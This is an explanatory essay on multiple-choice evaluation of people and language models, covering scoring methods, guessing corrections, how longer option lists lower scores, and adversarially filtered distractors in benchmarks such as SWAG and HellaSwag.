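# Choosing the best answer among many adversarial alternatives: people and language models compared

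## What does it mean to choose among adversarial alternatives?

In a multiple-choice test, people answer each question by picking one answer from a list. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the format to 1914, when Frederick Kelly proposed it as a quick way to measure how well students read. The US Army tried it on a large scale in 1917, and machine marking later helped spread it to college admissions and driving-permit exams. Researchers who test artificial intelligence adopted it for much the same reasons. Scoring takes no judgement, and people sit tests of the same kind, so it seems natural to compare a machine's score with a person's.

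That comparison is harder to read when the list is long and someone has picked the wrong answers because they mislead.

### One item and its parts

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions on what happens next in a video, drawn from the captions of short clips and films. One question begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She" and offers four endings: (a) she "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll", (b) she "smiles with someone as the music plays", (c) she is in the crowd, watching dancers, or (d) she nervously sets her fingers on the keys.

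The right answer is (d). Ending (c) conflicts with the opening, since she has just sat down on the stage. Ending (a) includes a bench, which could fit a piano scene, but the opening mentions neither a sister nor a doll. Ending (b) is harder to rule out, because a pianist could well smile at somebody while music plays. The reader has to decide that this is a less natural next step than starting to play.

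The text and its endings together are an *item*. The unfinished text is the *stem* (in other tests the stem is a full question), and each ending is an *option*. The option that the test's makers count as correct or best is the *key*, here (d), and the other three are *distractors*. *N* is the number of options including the key, so here N is 4. Someone who guesses blindly will be right 1/N of the time on average. This rate is the *chance level*, which is 25% for the piano item. A score means little unless we know how far above chance it is.

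A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items, scored in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks come with a *human baseline*, the score of a stated group of people on the same test. These baselines can differ in who took the test and how. For SWAG, Zellers and colleagues had five workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, answer 100 questions, and combined their answers by majority vote. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions that invite popular falsehoods, took its baseline from a single participant, who answered 250 of the questions without a list of options, with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. Neither baseline is obviously what an ordinary person would score working alone from the list of options.

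### Two ways for a language model to answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to follow instructions and answer questions.

One way to get an answer out of such a model uses those probabilities directly. The tester feeds in the stem, appends one of the options, and reads off the probability of each of the option's tokens in turn. If the option consists of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_k$, then

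$$P(\text{option} \mid \text{stem}) = P(t_1 \mid \text{stem}) \times P(t_2 \mid \text{stem}, t_1) \times \dots \times P(t_k \mid \text{stem}, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

The tester does this for every option, and the one with the highest probability counts as the model's choice. Longer options require multiplying more numbers below one, so testers often correct for length. In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues scored each true and false answer separately, without picking a single winner. The model's mark for each question was the true answers' share of the total probability.

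The other way is closer to what a student does. The model receives the question and all the options, each labeled with a letter or number, and writes text that ends by naming one. Current models usually write out their reasoning before choosing. According to Balepur and colleagues, testers mostly scored options one at a time until work published in 2023 showed that putting the question and all its options in the prompt was easy to score and matched how people take tests. This method soon became standard.

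The two procedures set different tasks, though they can look interchangeable in a table of results. When a tester scores the options one by one, the model is given only one at a time, so it cannot reject (c) by comparing it with (d), detect that two distractors are near copies, or favour whatever is at the top of the list. With all the options in the prompt, it can do all of these, whether they help or harm its answer. In a halfway version, the model is given the full list, but the tester reads off the probability of each label instead of having the model write an answer. Written reasoning followed by a named option is the nearest match for a comparison with people, who see all the options and can think before answering.

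### Correct answers and best answers

Some items have one true answer and several false ones. For example, "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?" has the options fuel, energy, matter and electricity. Energy is correct, and the other three would be wrong even if energy were not on the list.

The piano item works differently, because nothing in the stem rules out the woman smiling at someone. Zellers and colleagues asked the workers who checked their items to label each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and separately to pick the best and second-best endings. In the worked example, a person sits on a fence and points out horses to a camera. Riding a horse is the best continuation and standing in front of a podium is the second best, but the instructions label both as likely. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) covers both kinds of item in one description of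 the format, with a "correct (or best)" answer among distractors that are either incorrect or merely less appropriate.

Medical exam writers have thought about this longer than AI researchers have. The *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021), which the US National Board of Medical Examiners issues for people who write exam questions, includes a question about a 32-year-old man whose limbs have been growing weaker for four days. He had a respiratory infection ten days ago, and he has normal sensation but no reflexes. The question asks for the most likely diagnosis. The correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often follows an infection, but the guide notes that the four other options are "not wholly wrong". It ranks all five diseases by likelihood, with polymyositis, an inflammation of the muscles, second and poliomyelitis last. The answer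 is justified because experts would agree that Guillain-Barré syndrome is the most likely.

An option can be "best" only if all the options can be ranked on a common scale. The guide also prints a flawed item, which asks what is true about pseudogout, a joint disease. Its options include claims about heredity, pain, how common the disease is in women, and treatment. Even a student who knows the medicine cannot judge whether the claim about women is truer than the claim about pain, because the two do not share a scale.

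Even when people share a scale, they may disagree about which answer is best. Balepur and colleagues reprint a commonsense item about Ash, who failed a test, retook it and did well. The item asks whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. The key is "accomplished", yet people who rated the options found another one more plausible. A TruthfulQA item that appears in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) is a borderline case. It asks whether tap water is safe to drink, and the key is that it depends on where you are. Someone in a city with good pipes could defend a plain "yes". The key is better because it holds for every reader, but "yes" is less clearly false than "matter" is as an answer about heat and light.

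If only one option is true, a solver can eliminate each of the others by finding a single error in it. But when an item asks for the best answer, several options may contain no errors, and the solver has to weigh them against each other. In the piano item, for example, a person or model that judges (b) "possible" still has to compare it with the other options.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

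All distractors are meant to tempt someone, but *adversarial selection* is the narrower practice of choosing distractors because they mislead a particular solver. Writers on the subject have had quite different solvers in mind.

SWAG ("Situations With Adversarial Generations") uses wrong endings chosen to be hard for a machine to reject. A language model wrote them, and an algorithm kept the ones that a group of trained classifiers could not easily tell from real endings. Zellers and colleagues call a collection adversarial *with respect to a model* if the model has a high average error when it is tested on each item after training on all the others. This definition does not involve human performance. The ending about the sister with the doll was selected because it confused software, and it might not confuse a person.

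Distractors can also come from mistakes that people already make. TruthfulQA asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Nothing in particular happens, but many people believe it leads to arthritis. For a question about where Walt Disney's body is, Lin and colleagues took the true answers from a reference source: Disney was cremated, and his remains are in a cemetery in Glendale, California. They then searched the internet for misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and found false answers saying that the body is frozen, or buried under Disneyland or a Pirates of the Caribbean ride. Such answers can fool people who believe them. They can also fool a language model, because it learned from text that such people wrote, and so the falsehood is a likely continuation of the question.

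TruthfulQA uses "adversarial" in yet another sense, which shows how easily the meanings can be confused. It tested its draft questions on GPT-3, a leading OpenAI model at the time, and dropped those the model consistently got right, leaving 437. It then added 380 questions that were informed by this experience but not tested on the model. All the questions therefore target human misconceptions, but only the first 437, a little over half, also target a particular model. The filter also worked on whole questions, whereas SWAG's worked on individual wrong endings.

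In the third meaning, an expert writes distractors that nobody can dismiss without knowing the subject. The expert does not test them on a machine or draw them from a list of common errors. The Guillain-Barré item is of this type. All of its options are diseases that can cause weakness, so a student who knows only that the patient is weak cannot rule any of them out. The rule in the guide by Billings and colleagues is that options should be plausible and of the same kind, so that nothing gives away the correct answer. Such distractors are "hard for anyone" only in the sense that they are hard for any person or machine without the knowledge the item tests. A neurologist will not find the item hard.

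Readers can't always tell from a benchmark's name which of these they are dealing with. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) sorted twelve well-known benchmarks by the origin of their items. Four came from student exams and five from crowd workers. A model generated one, experts and a model together produced another, and TruthfulQA's own authors wrote the last.

We can call the common element a *trap*, meaning a distractor that a given solver would prefer to the key. Polymyositis may be a trap for a first-year student but not for a specialist. Arthritis is a trap for people who believe that cracking your knuckles causes it. Because traps depend on the solver, a list full of traps for people may contain very few for language models, and vice versa.

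### How long is a long list?

Multiple-choice questions traditionally have four or five options, according to Lee and Son (2026) in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*. The medical guide's range of three to seven distractors means four to eight options. MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, gives four options per question, but some newer benchmarks give ten. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) describes how MMLU's successor, MMLU-Pro, removed questions that most models found easy and raised the number of options to ten. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that MMMU-Pro, a test for models that can process images, also has ten options and a chance level of 10%.

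Experiments in 2026 used many more options. Lee and Son used up to 100 in a test of Korean spelling; with 100 options, blind guessing succeeds 1% of the time. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models 5 to 160 candidates, and 640 in some runs.

Medical examinations used lists this long earlier, partly in response to the complaint that "patients do not present with five choices". *Comparison of long-menu and single-best-answer multiple choice questions* (Cerutti, Stollar and colleagues, 2019) describes a format in which the student starts typing an answer and the computer narrows a hidden list to the matching entries. The list can be the complete International Classification of Diseases, which makes N far larger than 500. Even with the same number of options, this task differs from the one in the 2026 experiments, because the student never reads the whole list,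 while the model receives every candidate in its prompt.

They also favour different strategies. A solver can use *elimination*, rejecting options until one is left, or *generate and match*, working out an answer from the stem and then looking for it on the list. Either works with four endings to a piano scene. Elimination is hardly possible with a hidden list of diseases, because the student sees no options to reject before starting to type an answer. How a language model compares with a person at choosing the best answer therefore depends on how long the list is, whom its makers wanted the distractors to fool, and how each chooses.

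## How does a longer list of options change a score when ability stays the same?

Suppose a student scores 97% on a test with four options per question, then takes the same test with a hundred options per question, having learned and forgotten nothing in between. The new score could be 96% or 37%, and the examiner couldn't predict which from the first score alone.

A longer list of options can lower a score in two ways. Blind guesses succeed less often, and the solver sees more wrong options that might look better than the correct one. The standard correction for guessing accounts only for the first effect.

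### Correcting for lucky guesses

Assume that a solver knows the answer to a share $K$ of the items and picks at random on the rest. The expected score $A$ is then

$$A = K + \frac{1-K}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K = \frac{A - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}.$$

The second formula is the *correction for guessing*. It turns a chance-level score into 0% and leaves a perfect score at 100%. A score of 70% on four-option questions becomes 60%.

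The assumption that students either know the answer or guess can fit classroom results well. Loudon and Macias-Muñoz (2018), in *Item statistics derived from three-option versions of multiple-choice questions*, put 138 physiology questions to two university classes of about 330 students each. Different students got versions of each question with three, four or five options. Average scores were 84%, 82% and 80%. If 76% of students know the answer to a typical question and the others guess, the formula predicts 84%, 82% and 81%, so lucky guesses can explain nearly all of the difference.

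An examiner can also make the correction during marking by deducting $1/(N-1)$ of a point for each wrong answer. A blind guess then gains one point with probability $1/N$ and loses $1/(N-1)$ with probability $(N-1)/N$, which averages to zero. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied this rule to 31 language models, which could also decline to answer, and found that it ranked them much as plain accuracy does. This is expected, because for a solver that always answers, the penalty gives the same result as the formula above, and at a fixed N that formula rises linearly with accuracy, so it cannot change the order of two solvers.

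The correction is more useful when N varies. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, uses it because its questions have different numbers of options, and Lee and Son use it to compare scores from four options up to a hundred. It makes such scores more comparable, but it only accounts for lucky guesses. With a hundred options, guessing adds at most one point, and a raw score of 50% becomes 49.5%. If the solver scored 97% with four options, almost all of the drop from 97% to 50% remains after the correction.

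The formula assumes that people either know the answer or pick at random. It doesn't account for a solver who is misled, such as someone who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

### When every distractor is another chance to go wrong

The simplest way to put traps into the arithmetic is to give every distractor the same small probability $e$ of beating the key in the solver's judgement, independently of the others. The solver is right only if the key survives all $N-1$ comparisons:

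$$A = (1-e)^{N-1}.$$

We can call this the *fixed-trap model*. With $e$ at 1%, the score is 97% for four options, 91% for ten and 37% for a hundred. Correcting for guessing lowers the four-option score to 96% and the hundred-option score to 36%.

It is a strong assumption that each distractor fools a solver independently of the others. A solver who is unsure of an item will probably find several distractors more convincing than the key, while one who is sure of it will find none. Mistakes then cluster on the same items, and being fooled by five distractors on one item lowers the score no more than being fooled by one. Long lists therefore lower scores less than the fixed-trap model predicts.

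The *fixed-strength model* allows for some of this. It uses a rule that the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959: every option has a strength, and the solver chooses each option with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. If each distractor has strength 1 and the key has strength $v$, then

$$A = \frac{v}{v+N-1}.$$

A solver who scores 97% with four options has $v = 97$, since 97/(97 + 3) is 0.97. With a hundred options, the same solver scores 97/(97 + 99), or 49%. The key is still 97 times as strong as any one distractor, but the 99 distractors together are slightly stronger than the key.

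The standard third model comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from radar engineering. Each option gives the solver a noisy impression of how good it is, and the solver picks the option with the best impression. The noise follows a bell curve of width 1, and the key's impressions are better than the distractors' by $d'$ on average. This gives

$$A = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx,$$

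where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that one distractor's impression falls below $x$. A score of 97% with four options requires a $d'$ of about 3.2.

Here are the four accounts of the same 97% solver side by side:

| How the solver makes mistakes | 4 options | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 96% of items, guesses the rest | 97% | 96% | 96% |
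| Signal detection, $d'$ = 3.2 | 97% | 93% | 75% |
| Fixed strength, $v$ = 97 | 97% | 92% | 49% |
| Fixed trap rate, $e$ = 1% | 97% | 91% | 37% |

At ten options the predictions are still within about five points of each other. At a hundred they are almost sixty points apart.

For one attempt at an item, let $q$ be the share of all the distractors the examiner might have used that the solver would rank below the key. If the examiner draws $N-1$ of them at random, the chance that the key beats them all is $q^{N-1}$, and the expected score is the average of $q^{N-1}$ over all attempts. Zheng (2017) proved a result of this form for classifiers, which are programs that sort things into classes, in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*. If the classes come independently from one population and the classifier learns to score each class separately, its expected accuracy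 with $k$ classes is the average of the $(k-1)$th power of a quantity like $q$.

All four rows of the table fit this form and differ only in how $q$ varies. In the fixed-trap model, $q$ is always 0.99. For a solver who knows or guesses, $q$ is 1 on the known items and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 on the others. With four options, an attempt succeeds 97% of the time if $q$ = 0.99 and 99.7% of the time if $q$ = 0.999. Few tests are large enough to detect that difference. With a hundred options, the success rates are 37% and 91%.

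### Two solvers who change places

Differences of this kind can reverse a ranking. Suppose solver A is the fixed-strength solver, which scores 97% with four options and 49% with a hundred. Solver B knows the answers to 93.3% of the items and guesses on the rest. With four options, B scores 0.933 + 0.067/4, or about 95%, and loses to A by two points. With a hundred options, B scores about 93% and beats A by 44 points.

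The order flips early. A is still just ahead at six options, and B is just ahead at seven. Neither solver has changed at any point, and correcting for guessing does not restore the order, because it gives A 96% and then 49%, and B 93.3% both times. A is slightly unsure about every item, so a long list gives A many chances to slip. B is completely ignorant about a few items and cannot do much worse on them than with four options. (Lee and Son's spelling test contains a real pair like this: with easy distractors, the model EXAONE 4.0 led A.X 4.0 by 99.8% to 97.7% on four options and trailed it by 71.4% to 95.1% on a hundred.)

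A and B could be a person and a language model. Whichever leads by two points on a four-option test would not necessarily lead on a long list.

### Items of unequal difficulty

So far, we have assumed that solver A finds every item equally hard. Real tests mix easy and hard items, which matters when predicting a hundred-option score from a four-option average.

Let $p$ be the solver's chance of getting a particular item right with four options. Going to a hundred options multiplies the number of distractors by 33, from 3 to 99. In terms of $p$, the two trap formulas become

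$$A_{100} = p^{33} \quad\text{(fixed trap)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{100} = \frac{p}{33 - 32p} \quad\text{(fixed strength)}.$$

Both curves are convex, so they get steeper as $p$ rises. They stay low over most of the range and rise sharply just before $p$ reaches 1. For any convex curve, the average of its values at several points is at least as high as its value at the average of those points (Jensen's inequality).

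For example, suppose the solver is certain to get half the items right and has a 94% chance on each of the others when there are four options. The four-option average is still 97%. With a hundred options, the fixed-trap model gives 100% on the easy half and 13% on the hard half, for an average of 56%. Applying the model's formula directly to the 97% average would give 37%. In the fixed-strength model, the average is 66%, and applying the formula to the 97% average would give 49%.

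A prediction made from the average is therefore too low whenever items differ in difficulty, as long as the new distractors are no more misleading than the old ones. (The next section covers distractors selected to mislead.) The most uneven case is a solver who is certain of 96% of the items and at chance level on the other 4%. In the fixed-strength model, this solver scores 96% with a hundred options, the same as the solver who knows or guesses. So even a tester who was sure that the fixed-strength model was right, and that no item was below chance level, could conclude from a 97% average only that the hundred-option score is between 49% and 96%.

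Scores at several list lengths would give a better estimate of how a longer list changes a score. Researchers have the same problem when they test a classifier on a few classes and then use it on many. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) notes that accuracy usually falls as classes are added, by an amount that depends on the classifier and the data. Its method forecasts accuracy from the classifier's raw scores and its measured accuracy at several numbers of classes.

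### Distractors that nobody picks

In all of the trap models, a longer list changes the score only if the added distractors tempt someone. A distractor that no solver would ever prefer to the key has an $e$ or a strength of zero, so it doesn't affect the score. For example, adding "a teaspoon" to the question about heat, light and sound increases N but doesn't make the item harder, because even a student who has to guess will rule it out.

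*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* tested longer lists on language models by *answer pooling*, in which the model reads a passage and five questions about it, then assigns each question an answer from a shared list of twenty options. Every model was less accurate than with the usual four options per question, and the losses were uneven enough that gpt-oss-120b went from 3.5 points ahead of Gemma 3 12B to 2 points behind. When the researchers kept the list at twenty but replaced all the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other passages, every text model scored at least as well as it had with four options.

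Something similar may happen when a solver can work out the answer. On school maths problems, *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found no significant difference between five and eleven options for GPT-4o or the Llama models. But on a second set of reasoning problems, the number of options made a significant difference for every model.

Teachers have studied short lists for much longer, mostly because writing distractors is hard. The best-known summary is Michael Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis, which pooled 27 articles from eighty years of research. Going from four options to three raised the share of correct answers by about 4 percentage points on average, and going from five or four options to three had little effect on how reliably tests separated strong students from weak ones. Rodriguez recommended one correct answer and two plausible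 distractors because "in most cases, only three are feasible", as quoted in Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018).

Later trials have mostly found the same. Al-lawama and Kumwenda (2023), in *Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions*, randomly assigned final-year medical students to a fifty-item test with either five options or three. Two teachers made the three-option version by removing the two distractors they expected the fewest students to choose. The average score was 73% with five options and 75% with three, a difference well within chance, though only 53 students finished. Sunsundegui, Llorente-Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Number of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Questions*, had question writers drop the least relevant distractor from a random half of the four-option items in two medical exams,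 each with just over 200 students. The median item had 68% correct answers in both halves. Lucky guesses alone should have raised scores on the three-option items by three or four points. But items varied so much in difficulty that a gap of this size could easily have gone unnoticed, and the exams penalised wrong answers, which led many students to leave items blank rather than guess.

The effects are probably this small because most of the extra distractors attracted few students or none. In *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams*, Kilgour and Tayyaba (2015) analysed 480 five-option items from a British medical school. Of the 1,920 distractors, 55% attracted fewer than one student in twenty, and 18% attracted nobody. Only 34 items had four distractors that each attracted at least one student in twenty. When Kilgour and Tayyaba simulated removing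 the two least popular distractors from each item and randomly reassigned the students who had picked them, the average score rose from 68% to 71%.

Loudon and Macias-Muñoz could test this explanation directly because they removed distractors without knowing which ones students tended to choose. Scores hardly changed when the removed distractors had been unpopular, but noticeably more students got the three-option version right when popular ones had been removed.

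Extra options sometimes make a test harder. *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* describes an experiment in which a fifth option lowered the average score on 150 listening items from 57% to 54%. The guessing formula predicts the same drop, so the fifth option may not have misled anyone. *More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (1993) gives better evidence that a fourth option can mislead, since psychology students did better with three options than with four even after a correction for guessing. However, the two versions went to classes in different semesters, so the students may have differed.

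The classroom studies mostly compare three options with four or five, and the extra distractors are ones that a teacher struggled to think of, so these studies don't show that long lists are harmless. Longer lists can work better when the subject offers more good alternatives. Loudon and Macias-Muñoz cite research in which questions describing a patient's symptoms were more effective with 9 to 23 possible diagnoses than with five. Tweed (2019), in *Adding to the debate on the numbers of options for MCQs*, objects to discarding options just because few students pick them, since choosing some of these options would endanger a patient and an examiner would want to know who chose them.

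Rarely picked distractors can also lower a score substantially when an item has many of them. Most of these studies treat a distractor as ineffective if fewer than 5% of students pick it, which is reasonable when an item has four distractors. If each item has one distractor that misleads a solver 1% of the time, the score falls by about one point. In the fixed-trap model, 99 such distractors per item lower it by 63 points.

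## What happens when the wrong answers are selected to fool one side?

The distractors added so far have come from the same pool as the first three. A test-maker can also search that pool for distractors that a particular solver picks over the correct answer. This can lower the solver's score from near-perfect to almost zero without increasing the number of options.

Suppose a question has one correct ending and 1,000 candidate wrong endings. Solvers A and B would each prefer ten of the wrong endings to the correct one, and which ones fool A is independent of which ones fool B. If the test-maker picks three wrong endings at random, each solver has about a 97% chance of seeing none that fool it, so both score about 97% on a test with many such questions. If the test-maker instead tries all the candidates on A first and uses three of the ten that fool it, A gets every question wrong. B still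 scores about 97%, because each of the three has only a 1% chance of fooling B.

A and B are equally good at the task, but the results make B look like an expert and A look hopeless. A long list makes this easier to arrange, because only one of the 99 distractors has to fool A.

### How SWAG selected its wrong endings

SWAG uses wrong endings selected to fool a group of small computer programs. When people write wrong answers for a test, they tend to leave patterns of wording and length that the right answers lack. A program can then score well by learning the patterns instead of the task. Zellers and colleagues invented *adversarial filtering* to find wrong endings that no program could recognise by their style.

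For each stem, a language model first wrote 1,023 different endings. The filter then worked like this:

1. Assign nine of the generated endings to each stem.
2. Split the stems at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the 80% to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. Run the classifier on the other 20%. A generated ending is "easy" if the classifier rates the real ending above it. For each stem, swap two easy endings for others from the 1,023 that the classifier finds more convincing.
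5. Split the stems again, retrain the classifier, and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.

The new split in each round matters because a classifier could memorise the endings it trained on. Each round tests the classifier on stems left out of its training data, and every stem is eventually used for testing. The classifier's accuracy started at around 60% and ended close to chance.

This classifier combined four small programs that used features such as an ending's length, how predictable its words were, and the order of its most common words. It could not assess whether an ending made sense, so the filter selected endings in the right style, whether or not they were sensible.

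So workers on Mechanical Turk had to check the result by rating and ranking the real ending together with five of the nine selected ones. They put the real ending first 54% of the time and second 20%. In the remaining quarter of cases, Zellers and colleagues dropped the item or tried again with other endings. They also threw out generated endings that a worker had called gibberish or ranked best, and used three of the rest as distractors.

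On the 100 questions that made up the human baseline, a single worker scored 82.8%, one of the researchers scored 85%, and the majority vote of five workers scored 88%. The best model scored 59.2%. Within months, Google's language model BERT closed most of that gap by scoring above 86%.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) reran the filter on endings from SWAG's language model, but used BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the classifier. BERT-Large's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however many endings the filter swapped. The old language model wrote so differently from people that BERT could usually identify its endings, often without the stem. When they switched to endings written by GPT, a newer model from OpenAI, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

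A filter can only select wrong answers that are already in the pool. SWAG's pool contained many that could fool the small stylistic programs, but very few that could fool BERT.

### HellaSwag and the second selection

For the new benchmark, Zellers and colleagues used GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large to filter them. Some stems came from video captions, as in SWAG, and the others from how-to articles on the website WikiHow. People and BERT-Large took the test twice, once straight after the filtering and once in its final form:

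| | People, after filtering | BERT-Large, after filtering | People, final | BERT-Large, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video captions | 60% | 25.5% | 94.0% | 51.7% |
| How-to articles | 93.5% | 41.1% | 96.5% | 45.0% |
| Whole test | – | – | 95.6% | 47.3% |

Summaries of HellaSwag usually quote the last row, from which it seems that people find the test trivial and BERT finds it very hard. But on the video captions, people at first got two questions in five wrong. (They did better on the how-to articles, probably because those endings were about three times as long, which gave GPT more chances to write something absurd.)

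The improvement from 60% to 94% came from a second selection, by people. Workers saw each stem with six endings, the real one and five from the filter. After each round, Zellers and colleagues kept the three wrong endings that workers liked least and replaced the other two with new ones. They also removed workers who tended to prefer generated endings from the task. Finally, they kept the 25,000 video stems and 45,000 how-to stems on which workers were most likely to choose the real ending.

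The test-maker picked wrong answers that fooled solver A, then discarded any that also fooled solver B. B's score therefore partly reflects the discarding. The test-maker could just as easily have swapped A and B, or picked wrong answers that fooled both, and we shouldn't expect each design to produce the same gap between the two scores.

However, the second selection changed the scores more than the gap between people and BERT-Large. On the video captions, BERT-Large gained 26 points and people gained 34, so people's lead grew from about 35 points to 42. On the how-to articles, their lead shrank from 52 points to 51. Most of the lead already existed when only BERT had influenced the choice of endings.

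It would also be wrong to treat 60% as people's true score, because the key in a video item is whatever the caption said next, which may not be the best ending offered. A worker who picked a realistic ending written by GPT may not have made a mistake. Zellers and colleagues had to remove such endings to make the key defensible, but this also removed wrong endings that people merely found tempting. The procedure could not distinguish the two kinds of ending because its only evidence was that workers liked them.

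Like SWAG's 88%, HellaSwag's human score of 95.6% is the accuracy of a majority vote of five workers, which can be higher than the accuracy of the individual workers. If five workers each score 82.8% and make their mistakes independently, at least three of them will be right on 96% of questions. SWAG's vote was only 88% accurate, so the workers must often have missed the same questions, either because they fell for the same wrong answers or because the answer key was not the best answer. HellaSwag's 95.6% could come from workers who score about 82% each and err independently, or from workers who score about 95% each and all miss the same questions.

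Both human figures are far above BERT-Large's 47.3%, but the difference between them became important as models improved. On Zellers and colleagues' HellaSwag leaderboard, Facebook's RoBERTa reached 85.2% two months after the test came out, and GPT-4 reached 95.3% in 2023. A model at 85% is well behind the vote but might already match a typical worker.

### Traps that models share

Solvers A and B had unrelated traps, which is the worst case for fairness. Real models' traps appear to overlap. Every model that Zellers and colleagues tested did badly on HellaSwag, although BERT-Large, the model that the filter targeted, still scored highest. ESIM+ELMo, the best system from the SWAG experiments, played no part in the filtering, yet it fell from 59% on SWAG to 33% on HellaSwag. If the models' traps had been unrelated, HellaSwag would have been hard for BERT-Large but no harder than SWAG for the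 others.

Some of that fall may be due to the longer endings and the new subject matter. Another experiment in the same paper isolates the filter's effect by changing only the filter. On how-to items that people had not yet screened, BERT-Large scored 41% when it was also the filter. When the filter was BERT-Base, a model with a third as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), BERT-Large scored 63%. Without any filtering, its accuracy was somewhere between 70% and 90%. Wrong answers selected to fool the smaller model therefore also fooled the larger one fairly often, but less often than those selected using the larger model itself. Using the weak stylistic programs from SWAG as the filter hardly lowered BERT-Large's accuracy.

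Newer models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the four-option questions in MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same distractor 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the three distractors at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

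*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, reports an even higher figure, with models that miss a question choosing the same distractor 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In SWAG, by contrast, the vote of five workers beat the individuals.

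Shared traps make adversarial selection fairer between models and less fair between models and people. A distractor that fools one model will probably fool several others, so a filter built on a single model can lower the scores of the whole machine side. How far it lowers people's scores depends on how many of those traps people share, which neither of these comparisons measured. (Agreement on a wrong answer has another possible explanation, which is that the answer is right and the key is wrong. Strong models would then agree for the best of reasons.)

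Adversarial filtering also affects some models more than others. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models in turn as a filter and tested all 18 on the remaining items. Their filter removed whole items, as TruthfulQA's did, without changing the distractors. The filter trained many weak classifiers on random portions of the data, using the chosen model's internal representation of each item, and dropped the items that most of these classifiers got right.

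Nearly every model scored lower when a stronger model did the filtering. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set. After the strongest model filtered the set, no model scored above 45%, where guessing gives 33%. Filtering hurt the filter model itself most, usually dropping it several places in the ranking of 18 models and never raising it.

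The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filter may distort the comparison, or that it may leave so few solvable items that the models all score near chance and small random differences decide their order. Either way, the ranking is a less reliable guide to which model is better. They advise testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the performance of the model used to filter it.

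ANLI, a test whose questions people wrote to fool a particular model, shows a similar pattern. RoBERTa-Large was the target in the second and third rounds, and it scored well below chance on both. Like solver A, it would have done better by guessing at random.

An attacker can widen such differences. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky and Gureeva (2025) made small edits to MMLU questions that kept their meaning but lowered one model's score while barely affecting others. These edits were enough to change rankings. They changed wording rather than choosing wrong answers, but their result implies that models have weaknesses of their own as well as shared ones.

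### Distractors that are not wrong

A search for endings that a solver prefers to the key will turn up both endings the solver is wrong to prefer and good answers that the test's makers count as wrong. We call an answer *defensible* if a knowledgeable person could reasonably pick it over the key.

Longer lists are more likely to contain a defensible distractor, even when the distractors are chosen at random. By the same arithmetic as in the fixed-trap model, if 1% of the candidates are defensible, a four-option item has a 3% chance of containing at least one, and a hundred-option item has a 63% chance.

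This puts a ceiling on everyone's score. A perfect judge would recognise every defensible answer and, since they are all equally good, pick at random among them and the key. This judge would score 98.5% with four options and 63% with a hundred, without ever making a mistake. The fall looks exactly like the effect of traps in the previous section, and a reader cannot tell the two apart from the raw score, with or without the correction for guessing.

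Selecting distractors that fool a solver makes it much more likely that some are defensible. Suppose again that there are 1,000 candidates, ten of them defensible. The solver we use as the filter chooses five of the defensible candidates over the key, along with 15 that are plainly wrong. If we draw three distractors at random from these 20, there is a 60% chance that at least one is defensible, compared with 3% if we draw from all 1,000. If a better solver chooses only five plainly wrong candidates over the key, but still chooses the same five defensible ones, the chance rises to 92%. As the filter gets better at the task, a larger share of its "errors" are defensible answers.

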